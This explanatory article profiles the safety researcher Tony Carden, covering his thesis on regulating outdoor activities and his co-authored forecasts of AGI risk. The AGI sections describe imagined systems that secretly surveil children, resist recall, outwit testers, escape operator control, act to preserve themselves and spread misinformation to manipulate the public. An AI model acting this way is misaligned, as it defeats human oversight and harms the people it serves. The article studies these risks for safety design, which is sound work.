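# Tony Carden: safety regulation and human factors research on AGI risk

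## Carden's career and doctoral research on safety regulation

Tony Carden, who also publishes as Anthony W. Carden, is an Australian safety researcher. Carden leads the Ergonomics and Human Factors Unit at WorkSafe Victoria, the state's workplace safety regulator, and since 2019 has co-written papers and articles on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Carden's doctorate, from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, was on the regulation of kayaking, climbing, camping and similar trips.

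Carden's field, human factors and ergonomics (HFE), is the study of how people interact with technology and organisations, and its practitioners use it to design systems that are safe and work well. The University of Melbourne's *Ergonomics and human factors* defines the field to include whole work systems and processes as well as equipment. Much of Carden's research concerns sociotechnical systems, which are the people, organisations, rules and technology that together do a job, such as a road network with its drivers, police and regulators. In the papers Carden has co-written, AGI means an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, learn new ones and improve itself. The University of the Sunshine Coast's project page *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* contrasts it with narrow AI, which handles one task such as playing chess or driving.

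### From the outdoor sector to WorkSafe Victoria

Viristar's *The Influence of Regulatory Regimes on Outdoor Risk Management*, an article by a firm that trains outdoor staff in risk management, reports that Carden spent more than 20 years in led outdoor activities, which are those with a supervisor or instructor. WorkSafe Victoria's *Health and Safety Month 2025 presenter profiles* (2025) lists outdoor education and adventure guiding as well as work in housing construction, electricity distribution, property maintenance and security.

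Carden then did a doctorate under Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast. Salmon directed the university's human factors centre for a time and has more than twenty years of experience in applied research in areas such as road and rail safety, aviation, defence and healthcare. Carden was publishing with Salmon by 2017, received the doctorate in 2019, and continued to write papers from the centre afterwards.

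That centre, at the University of the Sunshine Coast, appears in print as both the *Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems* and the *Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science*. The university set it up in 2013 and formally recognised it in 2015. The "Systems Science" name is newer, but a university staff page uses it in the director's title and the old name in the titles of some research fellows.

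Carden's affiliations also overlap. A 2021 paper on safety standards places Carden at the university. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, April 2023) lists Carden under WorkSafe Victoria, but *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2024) lists Carden at the Sunshine Coast centre again. Carden most likely moved to the regulator between 2021 and 2023 and either kept a tie to the centre or appeared under an old address on a paper that took a long time to produce, though the author lists don't show which.

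Carden is Principal Ergonomist at WorkSafe Victoria. According to the regulator, Carden's current work centres on helping it and its partner organisations to learn and apply systems thinking. Carden also gives practical safety advice. In WorkSafe Victoria's August 2025 press release, *Tradies reminded most valuable asset isn't in the toolbox*, Carden advises construction workers to use mechanical aids instead of lifting heavy loads by hand. The regulator had by then accepted more than 3,000 claims since January 2023 from construction workers hurt by hazardous manual handling.

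### The thesis: many rules and little evidence

Carden's thesis, *Regulating safety in adventure activities* (2019), starts from the problem of how to regulate led outdoor activities. The businesses, community organisations and schools that run them take on some responsibility for keeping participants safe. External regulators have used statutes, standards and guidelines, and accreditation or licensing of organisations and individual leaders. Governments around the world have reviewed and reformed these arrangements after deaths and serious incidents. But there is little evidence that any one mechanism works better than another, so some places use several that partly overlap, and providers and the public remain unsure how best to regulate the sector.

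Carden did much of the fieldwork in Victoria, where activity providers began writing common operating standards in 2003. Other Australian states copied these standards, although Carden, Salmon and Goode (2017), in *Setting the standard*, judged that the drafting had lacked systematic rigour. Victoria's Education Department reformed its own safety guidelines in the early 2010s, and an accreditation scheme for camps and adventure activities followed. In *Structural reform of safety regulation for led outdoor activities* (2018), a conference abstract and one of Carden's few sole-author pieces, Carden writes that this mix of standards, guidelines and accreditation may do some good for safety management, but that it lacks coherence as a whole and the resulting confusion can harm the planning, management and delivery of outdoor education.

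Carden used Cognitive Work Analysis, a framework for studying complex sociotechnical systems in order to redesign them. The published papers mainly use one part of it, Work Domain Analysis (WDA), which maps a system from its purposes down to its physical objects and shows which parts serve which purposes.

### Work Domain Analysis, level by level

The clearest example is *Sociotechnical systems as a framework for regulatory system design and evaluation* (Carden, Goode and colleagues, 2019), a study of adventure activity regulations that had recently come into force. It described the regulatory system at five levels. The levels and the first example below come from the study. The other examples illustrate what an analyst might enter at each level.

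1. Functional purposes: what the system is for. One purpose of these regulations was ensuring safe activities.
2. Values and priority measures: the yardsticks for judging whether the system is achieving its purposes. The rate of serious injuries among participants would be one.
3. Purpose-related functions: the jobs that someone has to do if the purposes are to be met, such as checking that operators are competent.
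4. Object-related processes: what the objects at the bottom level make possible. An audit form, for instance, allows an auditor to record that an operator has no emergency plan.
5. Cognitive objects: the things the system has to work with. In a WDA of a power station this level would hold pumps and valves. A regulatory system consists largely of documents and the information in them, hence "cognitive" objects, such as the audit form itself.

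The analyst then links entries on neighbouring levels. The links up from an entry show why it is there, and the links down show how the system is supposed to achieve it. For example, the audit form is used to record gaps in an operator's planning. Recording them is part of checking competence, which should reduce injuries, and reducing injuries is what ensuring safe activities means. An object with no path upward serves no purpose in the system, and if the paths down from a purpose run out, the system lacks the means to achieve it.

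Carden and the other authors found a problem of that second kind. The functions and objects that the regulations gave the new system did not fully support its purpose of ensuring safe activities.

An analyst can reach this sort of conclusion on the day a law takes effect, before there are any accident figures. This matters because, according to the same paper, regulators have no established methods for evaluating their own systems and scant evidence that those systems improve safety. (Carden and colleagues finished the article well before the thesis. It went online in March 2017, although the journal issue is from 2019.) WDA can show that a purpose lacks support on paper, but it can't show how many people will get hurt as a result, and its findings depend a good deal on what the analyst decides to include in the map.

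One way to reduce that dependence is to involve people who know the domain, as Carden did in Victoria. In a set of studies in 2017, Carden interviewed a range of activity providers, including outdoor education teachers, and combined what they said with a document search to model the state's whole regulatory system. In *Work Domain Analysis of a Regulatory System to Support System Redesign*, Carden, Goode and Salmon (2018) describe using a model of that system in interviews with domain experts to find problems with its structure, efficiency and effectiveness. The system they mapped was a collection of loosely connected instruments and agencies. In a workshop, providers and representatives of all the main regulatory instruments also came up with design ideas for reform.

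The most concrete results are in a later paper on a safety standard for Australian adventure activity providers. Carden, Goode and Salmon (2021), in *Simplifying safety standards*, used WDA on the standard's proposed structure and found four faults:

- It contained a high number of compliance requirements.
- It confused mandatory requirements with optional ones.
- It came with no educational material to support it.
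- It offered no reliable way to measure how well the system was performing.

The last fault is a gap at the second level of the map, and it is serious because without a measure nobody can find out whether the standard works. The team then designed what they called an "ideal" structure. The standard's developers accepted some key recommendations and rejected others, so the method influenced the standard, which many academic analyses of regulation don't do. The paper's results are about the standard's structure and don't show whether the revised version made anyone safer.

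### Is a kayak trip a complex system?

This work assumes that methods from aviation and nuclear power also suit led outdoor activities such as canoeing. Some people thought this was silly, arguing that these activities are too simple to warrant an approach designed for complex sociotechnical systems. Carden and Salmon (2017) addressed the objection in *Simply Complex*, and Carden, Goode and Salmon (2017) answered it at greater length in a journal article, *Not as simple as it looks*.

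They broke a typical outdoor work system into its features and compared these with the established characteristics of complex systems and of sociotechnical systems. The system matched both. Even if the participant's experience is simple, the work behind it involves leaders, equipment, logistics, planning and a supporting organisation. In such a system, some risks come from interactions between the parts rather than from any single part. Most risk assessment forms take hazards one at a time, so they tend to miss these risks.

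The answer addresses the objection that the methods don't apply. It gives less support to the stronger conclusion in both papers, that these methods are "required" if practice and safety are to improve. Most organised work would probably count as complex and sociotechnical in a comparison of this kind, and a method can fit a domain without working better than one that takes less effort. Testing whether it works better would mean using both methods on the same outdoor programs and seeing which identified more of what later went wrong.

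### The case against relying on self-regulation

Viristar sets out several of Carden's principles for designing a regulatory system. Regulations should act mainly on management, because the safety engineer Nancy Leveson found that management's commitment to safety was the most important factor in accidents. They should be generic and avoid specifying too much. The system should not rely on self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules.

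Carden draws on Neil Gunningham, a scholar of regulation, who found that pure self-regulation rarely achieves social objectives because the interests of private firms and the public diverge. One of Gunningham's cases is the American nuclear industry, which created a body to set its own safety standards after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The body had no legal power to enforce those standards and had to turn to the government regulator for support.

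In the outdoor sector, four students drowned after their school group set out by kayak into Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England, on 22 March 1993. Outdoor centres there worked under voluntary codes at the time. One of the group's two instructors had previously paddled a total of 400 metres, neither carried flares or a radio, and nobody at the centre raised the alarm when the group failed to return. Britain then created a licensing authority for adventure activities. New Zealand brought in specific legislation after seven people on an outdoor program drowned in the Mangatepopo Gorge in 2008.

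Government rules have not reliably prevented disasters either. New Zealand's adventure regulations, which have a reputation as a model for the world, required an independent safety audit for visits to the volcanic island Whakaari, but 22 people died when it erupted in December 2019. When a young person was killed on a home-made ropes course in Australia in 2001, the coroner blamed both an ineffective accreditation system and government inspectors who had missed the problems. Viristar grants that self-regulation may work for large, capable companies with a reputation to lose, but adds that the outdoor industry has few of those. Gunningham prefers a blend of self-regulation, government regulation and third-party oversight.

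Carden warns against *relying* on self-regulation but does not call for abolishing it, so his principle is compatible with a blend. His reasoning about incentives seems sound, particularly for a sector made up of small operators. The evidence is thinner, consisting of analogies with other industries and a few terrible accidents, and accidents have happened under both kinds of regime. Comparing injury rates between differently regulated places would settle the matter, but Carden notes at the start of the thesis that little evidence of that sort exists.

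### Publications on AGI

Carden's AGI work began in the year of the doctorate, and all of it is joint. Besides Salmon, the main collaborators are these:

- Peter Hancock is a professor at the University of Central Florida whose research covers human performance and people's trust in machines.
- Scott McLean is a human factors research fellow at the Sunshine Coast who took a doctorate on applying HFE methods to sport.
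- Gemma Read, who had already worked with Carden on the adventure regulations, later became director of the Sunshine Coast centre.

The publications that name Carden date from 2019 to 2024. The first two were articles for general readers in The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The University of the Sunshine Coast lists both under its AGI project, a three-year study with funding from the Australian Research Council.

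- January 2019: *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, by Salmon, Hancock and Carden.
- December 2020: *The ghost of Christmas yet to come*, by Salmon, Read, McLean, Carden and Jason Thompson, about an imaginary AI that takes over from Santa.
- 2021: Salmon, Carden and Hancock, in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, make the case for using HFE methods on AGI. The article first came out in 2020.
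- 2022: Salmon, McLean and colleagues, in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, present a conference paper on an imagined combat drone under AGI control.
- 2023: *Summoning the demon?*, the conference paper by Read and colleagues, is about the same drone.
- 2023: ten HFE researchers, Carden among them, each give their own written answers to three questions about AGI in a joint journal article.
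- 2024: McLean and colleagues forecast the risks of an AGI that manages road traffic.
- 2024: Salmon, McLean and colleagues, in *When tomorrow comes*, give the full journal account of the drone study.

Carden is not the first author of any of these publications, and the ideas in them belong to the teams, except in the ten-author article, which attributes Carden's answers to Carden by name. Carden was also interviewed alone about AGI on the Sydney radio station 2SER, in *Artificial General intelligence*, which is undated but comes from Carden's Sunshine Coast period.

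No AGI publication by Carden from 2025 or 2026 has been found. Salmon has continued to publish on AI risk, as sole author of *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (February 2025) and as a listed author of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts.

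## The case for human factors in AGI design

Carden's published argument about AGI starts with an article he wrote with Salmon and Hancock for The Conversation in January 2019. They argue that an AGI could do enormous harm without any ill will, and that the controls that keep people in check won't be enough to prevent it. They think HFE has methods for working out what else is needed and for testing it on paper before any AGI exists.

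The idea of harm without malice comes from *Life 3.0* (2017), a book by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. A very capable system will find more efficient ways to do its job and devise its own strategies, some of which could be terrible for people. Salmon, Hancock and Carden imagine an AGI assigned to prevent HIV that decides to kill everyone who carries the virus. They also imagine a military drone that wipes out an entire community to make sure of its target.

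The argument only needs it to be possible for a system to know what its designers meant and still not act on it. These examples sound a bit silly because a system clever enough to carry out such a plan would surely know what its designers meant, but it might not act on that knowledge. The authors also include malice in their list of risks, since people could use AGI for terrorism and cyber-attacks.

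### Three sets of controls

Controls, in this work, are safety measures of any kind, from laws and procedures to decision rules inside a machine. According to the 2019 Conversation article, many controls on human behaviour rely on people's consciousness, emotions and moral values, and an AGI needs none of these to cause harm. The authors therefore want researchers to develop and test three sets of controls:

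- Controls on developers, to make sure that they create safe systems. Regulation of AGI designers is an example.
- Controls inside the AGI, such as "common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules.
- Controls on the wider system in which the AGI will operate, such as codes of practice, monitoring systems and infrastructure.

The point about morals and emotions is weaker than it seems, because many controls on people work even on those with no conscience. Requiring two people to sign a large payment, for instance, protects a bank against staff who would steal. The audits that Carden studied in the outdoor sector work partly in this way, as do many of the measures on the authors' list for the wider system. So there is good reason to worry about what goes inside the machine, but less reason to think that familiar outside controls will fail because an AGI has no conscience. If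 they fail, it will more likely be because the AGI is good at finding ways round them.

To find out which controls are missing, the authors propose a cycle of modelling:

1. Model the controls that already exist in a particular system.
2. Model how an AGI would probably behave under those controls, and look for safety risks.
3. Work out where the gaps are and design new controls to fill them.
4. Model the system again with the new controls in place, to see whether the risks have gone.

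The University of the Sunshine Coast based its AGI project on this, aiming to design and test controls in each of the three sets and to produce guidelines for the fields that AGI would enter. Salmon, the chief investigator, wrote in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, that the team had identified the risks of two imagined AGIs, a combat drone and a road traffic manager, and was developing recommendations for controls based on them. Carden also discussed the subject in the 2SER radio interview, which the station introduced by asking how advanced AGI is and what happens if it goes wrong.

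### SantaNet

In December 2020, Carden and four colleagues applied the argument to a deliberately absurd case in another article for The Conversation. They imagined SantaNet, an AGI that replaces Santa and has one night to deliver a present to every deserving child in the world.

SantaNet has to know which children deserve a gift, so it might set up covert mass surveillance of children all year. The authors don't say which controls would stop which behaviour, but the wider system seems the natural place to deal with this one, through privacy law and a regulator with the power to inspect SantaNet's data. A decision rule inside SantaNet against secret monitoring would also help, but outsiders would still need a way to check that SantaNet followed it.

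There are about 2 billion children under 14, and SantaNet could make its one-night job easier by shortening the list of "good" children. It could make the standard for "good" stricter or give children incentives to misbehave. This calls for controls inside the AGI, above all a definition of "good" that SantaNet can't change. But a fixed definition doesn't address the incentives, because a child who responds to them really has misbehaved. Somebody outside the AGI would have to monitor the naughty list and investigate why it was growing.

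SantaNet might also try to use up all of Earth's resources making toys, because its goal covers only presents. The authors adapt this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AGI that turns the planet into a paperclip factory. Children on the naughty list traditionally get coal, so SantaNet might expand coal mining on a huge scale too. Controls on the wider system, such as mining permits and limits on what suppliers may sell, would slow this down. But the underlying fault is that the developers set a goal with no limit on the resources SantaNet may use to reach it. A rule that developers must build in such a limit, and show before launch that it works, would catch the problem earlier.

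The authors also ask what SantaNet would do if its drones were refused access to airspace on Christmas Eve. The refusal is a control on the wider system, but SantaNet would treat it as one more obstacle to delivering everything before sunrise. External controls therefore depend partly on internal ones, because SantaNet has to be built to accept a refusal. The authors chose all these behaviours, so the exercise shows how a harmless goal could lead to harm but not how likely that is.

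### Fifteen categories of method

Salmon, Carden and Hancock made the case to specialists in their 2021 paper. Their example was Prometheus, an imagined AGI from the story that opens *Life 3.0*. In the part of the story that Nautilus published, its makers, the Omegas, use Prometheus to earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks such as transcribing audio. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably. For each of these, the Omegas have it design a small narrow AI that does only that task. They run these programs on Amazon's cloud, and if the work is good, nobody can tell that an AI did it.

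This suits HFE well, because much of the risk lies outside the machine. The Omegas exercise some control by limiting what they release, but the marketplace's operators and customers don't know there is anything to control.

The paper identifies fifteen categories of HFE method and considers how each could be used in designing an AGI. It concludes that all fifteen could contribute, although certain methods need extending. This finding is little help in choosing between the categories, and it comes from HFE researchers assessing their own field's methods against a fictional AGI.

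*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, May 2023) collects ten researchers' written answers to three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which HFE concepts matter most for it, and how HFE can help. The researchers wrote independently and could make only minor corrections afterwards, so the article preserves their disagreements.

Some of the methods they suggest are standard in other workplaces. Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines, and Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University would also consider which tasks people want to hand off. Salmon would use work on situation awareness, meaning how well those involved know what is going on, to check that an AGI and the people around it understand events in compatible ways. Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham suggests using the "values" level of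 a Work Domain Analysis to record what matters to people in a given field.

McLean is the most specific about how HFE methods need to be extended. Most give a static picture of a system and many are slow to carry out, while an AGI might learn and change very quickly. Some also assume a hierarchy, but future systems may look more like networks. McLean proposes combining the methods with computer simulation. Read expects many traditional HFE concepts to become redundant, since a superintelligent AGI would probably design its own interfaces and people would be unable to monitor it directly.

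### Carden's own answers

Carden complains in the 2023 article that efforts to control AI risk stay mostly within computer science, led by developers who stand to profit from AI. Carden expects catastrophic risks to come from malicious use and from AGI whose values diverge from people's, with self-improvement making both worse. Problems with existing AI, such as biased training data, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth among its owners, would probably carry over to AGI. Carden adds that people have neglected the hazards that could arise early in AGI development.

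Those early stages matter because Carden expects progress from narrow AI to AGI to be gradual. As each new ability appears, analysts can ask how it will interact with the people and organisations around it, and with the changes that earlier abilities have already caused. Suppose an AI office assistant that could only draft payments gains the ability to send them. If the office has already let go the clerk who checked the drafts, the new ability is more dangerous than it would have been while the clerk was there.

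Carden proposes combining many kinds of model, including agent-based models, which simulate large numbers of individual actors, and using AI to handle the volume of analysis. Carden considers legal constraints and "value alignment" (the attempt to give AI systems values that match human ones) essential but insufficient. Carden thinks the risks of AGI are probably impossible to eliminate because there is so much money and motivation behind it, and that the task is to mitigate them.

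Salmon and colleagues report a clear consensus that AGI could pose a significant threat to human health and wellbeing, but this understates some differences of opinion. Cooke thinks AGI is impossible and a distraction from useful narrow AI. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, is far more worried about people who trust existing AI too much, such as Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat while the car drives itself.

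### Can analysts model a system more capable than they are?

A list of methods doesn't show that any of them would work on an AGI. The weak point in the 2019 cycle is the step where analysts model how the AGI will behave. They can only include behaviours they have thought of, and a more capable system could think of others. Modelling again after adding controls doesn't fix this, because it tests the controls against the same imagined behaviours and would miss any route that nobody foresaw.

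Carden's gradualism is probably the best reply. Analysts who assess each new ability as it appears have real behaviour to look at and are never far behind the system. This stops working if abilities arrive in a jump, and the self-improvement that Carden expects to magnify the risks might cause one. Using AI for the analysis would help people keep up, but they would have to trust that AI. McLean's simulations could cover far more cases than a workshop, though somebody would still have to decide how the simulated AGI behaves.

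By 2023 Hancock, who co-wrote the 2019 call to act, expected that an AGI would try to remove any limits people set and would most likely succeed. Hancock also expected HFE to have little influence on companies that put profit first.

Still, some gaps in protection can be found without forecasting what an AGI will do. Two examples are that nobody has the authority to switch a system off, or that nobody would notice it had gained access to a bank account. These are gaps however clever the system is. Carden's work on the adventure regulations found similar faults without predicting any accidents. HFE methods seem strongest at finding such gaps, but they can't show that the existing protections are enough.

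Other researchers have begun to try similar methods on existing AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies System Theoretic Process Analysis, an established method for finding hazards across a whole system, to the processes of developing and integrating an AI system. It names opacity and uncertainty about the AI's capabilities as special challenges, and both would presumably be worse with an AGI. *Engineering a Safer World*, a post on modelling the loss of control over AI, says that analysts at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, started some of their risk modelling from an example by Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose findings Carden used in research on regulation. Ideas from systems safety are therefore reaching people who work on AI, although Salmon felt in 2023 that the AI safety world did not fully understand what HFE could do.

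### How long there is to prepare

The 2019 article in The Conversation cites estimates that AGI will arrive between 2029 and the end of the century, and describes the next decade or so as critical. The University of the Sunshine Coast reports a consensus that AGI will be here by 2050. That claim was too strong, because the range in the 2019 article extends fifty years past that date, and in 2023 Neville Stanton, another of the ten researchers, cited predictions ranging from 50 to 100 years away to never.

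Even so, 2050 is nearer the start of the 2019 range than its end. Carden wrote in 2023 that the timing of AGI remained uncertain but that estimates kept getting earlier.

Salmon, writing alone in February 2025, seems undecided about whether AGI will arrive, saying that it may never come but also that it will "eventually be with us, and likely sooner than we think". The case for starting early doesn't depend much on a precise date, because regulation takes a long time to develop. Victoria's outdoor sector began writing common standards in 2003 and was still reforming its rules a decade later, and AGI is much harder to regulate than outdoor activities.

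### Controls on developers

In the same article, Salmon describes regulation as crucial but only part of a network of controls that also includes standards, training and incident reporting. Salmon also wants controls on the interactions between AI systems, people and organisations, because safety depends on how these behave together. This shifts the emphasis from the three sets, which group controls by where they apply. If two companies' AI agents each behave acceptably alone but cause harm together, it isn't obvious which developer's controls have failed.

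Developers had by then accepted some controls on themselves. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments are close to the controls on developers that Salmon, Hancock and Carden called for in 2019, although nothing suggests that their article influenced them.

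The commitments are voluntary, and Carden warns in his regulatory work against relying on an industry to police itself. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so it could keep its commitments and still take risks that an outside regulator would not accept.

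## Risk forecasts for two imagined AGI systems

In 2019, Salmon, Hancock and Carden called for researchers to model AGI before it existed, but few people were publishing such work. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues searched three academic databases in August 2020, followed up reference lists, and ended with 16 peer-reviewed journal articles on AGI risk. Eight were philosophical discussions and five used some form of modelling. Only three of the 16 described what the AGI would do.

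That makes forecasting hard, because most risk assessment methods need a description of the system's tasks and goals. An analyst who knows only that an AGI is very intelligent can warn that it might escape human control, but can't point to the part of the system where this would happen. McLean and colleagues also found no studies of AGI in defence, although nine of the 45 AGI projects in a 2017 survey had military connections. They suggest that the military research is either confidential or not about risk.

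The review left out conference papers, books and preprints, and computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. The authors acknowledge that this partly explains the shortage they found. They still think the shortage matters, because policymakers who rely on peer-reviewed research may not take the risks seriously without it. Outside HFE, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the review's six categories of risk as one of the frameworks in the repository's collection.

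The review's six authors then worked with Carden and Brandon King, a colleague at the Sunshine Coast centre, on forecasts for the combat drone and the road traffic manager, which they called MILTON.

### Describing a system that does not exist

The team began each forecast with an envisioned world, a detailed description of a system that does not yet exist, written so that people can analyse it. Planners have used envisioned worlds in business, technology and space travel.

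McLean and colleagues developed MILTON's world in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which jobs in today's road system an AGI could do. In the other two, they built a Work Domain Analysis, starting with MILTON's goals, then working out which people, machines and infrastructure it would need. They also considered privacy, human rights and whether the public would trust MILTON. For the existing road system, they used a model Carden had co-written of who controls what in Australian road transport.

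MILTON, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, belongs to the government of one Australian state and starts work around 2050, when self-driving cars share the roads with human-driven ones. Its goals are to make road transport safer, more efficient, and environmentally and economically sustainable. MILTON controls self-driving vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems, and reaches the public through apps, radio and social media. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

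### Broken Nodes and the combat drone

For the drone, the team used a method called Broken Nodes (WDA-BN). The analyst takes one entry, or node, from a finished Work Domain Analysis, supposes that it fails, and works out what harm could follow in the rest of the system. The analyst then moves on to the next node.

Suppose the drone's map includes the function "tell soldiers from civilians". If this function fails, the drone can't keep civilian casualties low, which is one of the values people would judge it by. The analyst can also break that value directly. If the drone gives no weight to civilian lives, it will kill people it should have spared, even if its sensors and weapons work perfectly.

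Salmon and colleagues reported in 2022 that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other values, or becomes so intelligent that people can no longer manage it, rather than when it performs poorly. Although the method is about failure, it probably led to this finding because it breaks values as well as functions. Read and colleagues reported the same main finding in 2023, after the team had added other methods.

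In the full account of 2024, Salmon and colleagues combined Broken Nodes with a second method, Broken Links, and sorted the drone's risks into five categories. The examples below are illustrations, not cases from the article:

- **Sub-optimal performance:** the drone does its job badly, for instance by mistaking a tractor for a rocket launcher.
- **Goal alignment:** the drone pursues its goal at the expense of other values. It might bomb a hospital because an enemy commander is inside.
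- **Super-intelligence:** the drone becomes too capable for people to manage, and learns to predict and avoid their attempts to recall it.
- **Over-control:** this presumably means that people restrict the drone so tightly that it can't do its job, such as by making it wait for approval before it dodges a missile.
- **Enfeeblement:** this usually means that people lose abilities by depending on AI. Officers might forget how to plan a mission without the drone.

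The team judged that existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but that goal alignment and super-intelligence risks were new to conventional safety management. Engineers can test how often a drone mistakes tractors for rocket launchers, improve it and test it again. Testing may not work for the other two kinds of risk, because a drone that bombs the hospital may be doing exactly what its specification requires, and one that can outwit its operators may also be able to outwit its testers.

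Still, goal alignment risks are less new than the team suggests. Regulators have long dealt with companies that put output ahead of safety, and Carden himself argues against relying on self-regulation because private and public interests differ. The difference with AGI is that the equipment itself has the conflicting goal, and regulators cannot fine or prosecute a drone. Super-intelligence is more clearly new, because no regulator has ever overseen something more capable than people at almost everything.

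### Broken Links and MILTON

In the traffic study, published online in December 2023, McLean and colleagues used only the Broken Links method to find risks. The method builds on Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which describes a system as linked networks of tasks, agents and information. Researchers had already used EAST on air traffic control and submarine control rooms.

Carden was one of six authors who built MILTON's networks at a two-day workshop. They identified:

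- Five main tasks, which they divided into 37 smaller ones. The five are operating the road system, monitoring it, operating MILTON, managing MILTON and managing public relations. Only the task of managing MILTON is under human monitoring.
- 33 agents, including MILTON itself, cyclists, police, insurers, cameras and personal apps.
- 41 pieces of information, from traffic status and crash data to MILTON's plans and its "imagination", meaning its simulations of different courses of action.

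The two authors who had missed the workshop reviewed the networks and suggested changes. Carden and the other five then checked the revised versions independently until they all agreed. Four of the team worked out which information should pass along each link, and Carden helped review the result.

The search for risks then went as follows:

1. Choose a link, such as the one from MILTON to the drivers of partly self-driving cars.
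2. Choose a piece of information that should pass along it, such as traffic status.
3. Suppose that the information doesn't arrive, and write down what could go wrong. The drivers might choose poor routes and make the road system less efficient.
4. Record which of MILTON's goals would suffer, and add a new category if the harm lies outside those goals.
5. Repeat this for the other information and the other links.

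McLean carried out the search, Salmon checked it and the remaining authors reviewed it. King sorted the risks into categories. Carden therefore had a documented role in building the networks and reviewing later stages, but not in first identifying the risks.

### When MILTON's goals don't arrive

One of the broken links runs from the task of managing MILTON to the task of operating it. This link should carry MILTON's objective functions, which define its goals and how it should weigh them against each other.

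If pedestrian deaths rose, the human managers might decide that MILTON should give safety more weight and journey times less. If the new objectives never reached MILTON's operations, it might go on favouring fast traffic while its managers believed they had fixed the problem. McLean and colleagues go further and write that MILTON may choose its own functions and potentially remove itself from its operators' control to achieve its own goals, which they count among the risks of escape from human control.

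The first half of this is easy to believe, but the second half needs another assumption. A system that receives no objectives might stop, or carry on with its old ones. It would escape only if escaping served one of its goals. The paper cites Nick Bostrom's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent will seek resources, resist being switched off and try to improve itself, because these help with almost any goal. But if Bostrom is right, MILTON might try to escape even when its objectives arrive intact, so repairing the link would not remove the risk.

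The exercise is still useful to a designer because it identifies a particular handover that needs protection. For example, MILTON could confirm each change of objectives, and people could check its behaviour against the new ones. This assumes that an AGI would receive its goals as clear instructions. Current AI systems also pick up tendencies in training that nobody wrote down, and those don't pass along any single link.

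Several other risks of escape arise if information from MILTON doesn't reach its human controllers. Without its plans, they can't compare what it intends to do with what they told it to do. Without its simulations, they may not learn that it is considering something harmful until it acts. The authors conclude that controllers need to know what an AGI is aware of as well as what it does, and call this a new direction for research.

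### Counting the risks

The team identified 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. A risk could belong to several categories, so the columns below add up to more than those totals.

| Category | Task links | Agent links | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
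| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Escape from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

McLean and colleagues write that more than 80% of the risks related to safety and efficiency. This may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the published counts, because a risk could fall into both categories. The share would be 87% if no risk did, and 50% if every efficiency risk was also a safety risk. There was some overlap, since their example of a risk with two categories is one that affects both safety and efficiency.

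The counts are also a poor guide to which risks matter most, because they depend on how finely the team divided up the information. Splitting "crash and injury data" into two entries, for example, would produce more safety risks without making the roads more dangerous. The study does not estimate how likely or severe each risk is, so the 21 risks of escape could easily matter more than the 183 safety risks.

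The authors describe harm to learning and improvement as a core finding. They coded 362 of the 363 risks as a threat to improvements in MILTON, the road system or both. But the method almost guarantees this result, because every risk begins with somebody failing to receive information they need. The authors admit that the harm missing data would do to MILTON's performance may seem obvious. They reply that AI risk research has rarely looked at what an AGI would do in a particular field, and that a list of the data a traffic AGI would need is more useful than a general warning about bad data.

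The public relations risks are less predictable. If MILTON doesn't tell people how it is performing, they may stop trusting it, and the government may remove it. The paper presents this as a risk that was missing from earlier AGI research. It is a risk to the project, but the public's ability to get rid of MILTON is also a safeguard, and an AGI that was very good at public relations could weaken it.

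### What the network suggests about manipulation

Some of the more interesting forecasts came from drawing the networks, before the researchers broke any links. MILTON would probably have no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so it would have to influence them through apps and the media. Personal apps were the best-connected agent in the network. McLean and colleagues worry that MILTON could use these channels to spread misinformation, perhaps in a campaign to get human drivers off the road. It could also lobby governments or persuade insurers to raise drivers' premiums. Eventually, MILTON might decide that roads cause too many deaths and recommend abolishing road transport.

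The paper says the agent network used in this analysis included only two-way links between MILTON and other agents. With 32 other agents, that allows at most 64 links, but the paper reports 546.

Most likely, they measured a full network and then broke only MILTON's links. The 546 links are about half of the 1,056 possible one-way links among 33 agents, which fits the reported density of 0.51. The cyclists' score implies 18 outgoing links, but they would have at most one if the network contained only MILTON's links. MILTON is also at one end of every broken agent link that the authors give as an example.

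If this is right, the measurements and the list of risks cover different things. The 222 agent risks would leave out a failure between the police and an ambulance crew, for example, even though a traffic AGI could make such failures more or less common. The authors list leaving out links between other agents as a limitation and describe their results as a subset of the potential risks.

### Missing information and false information

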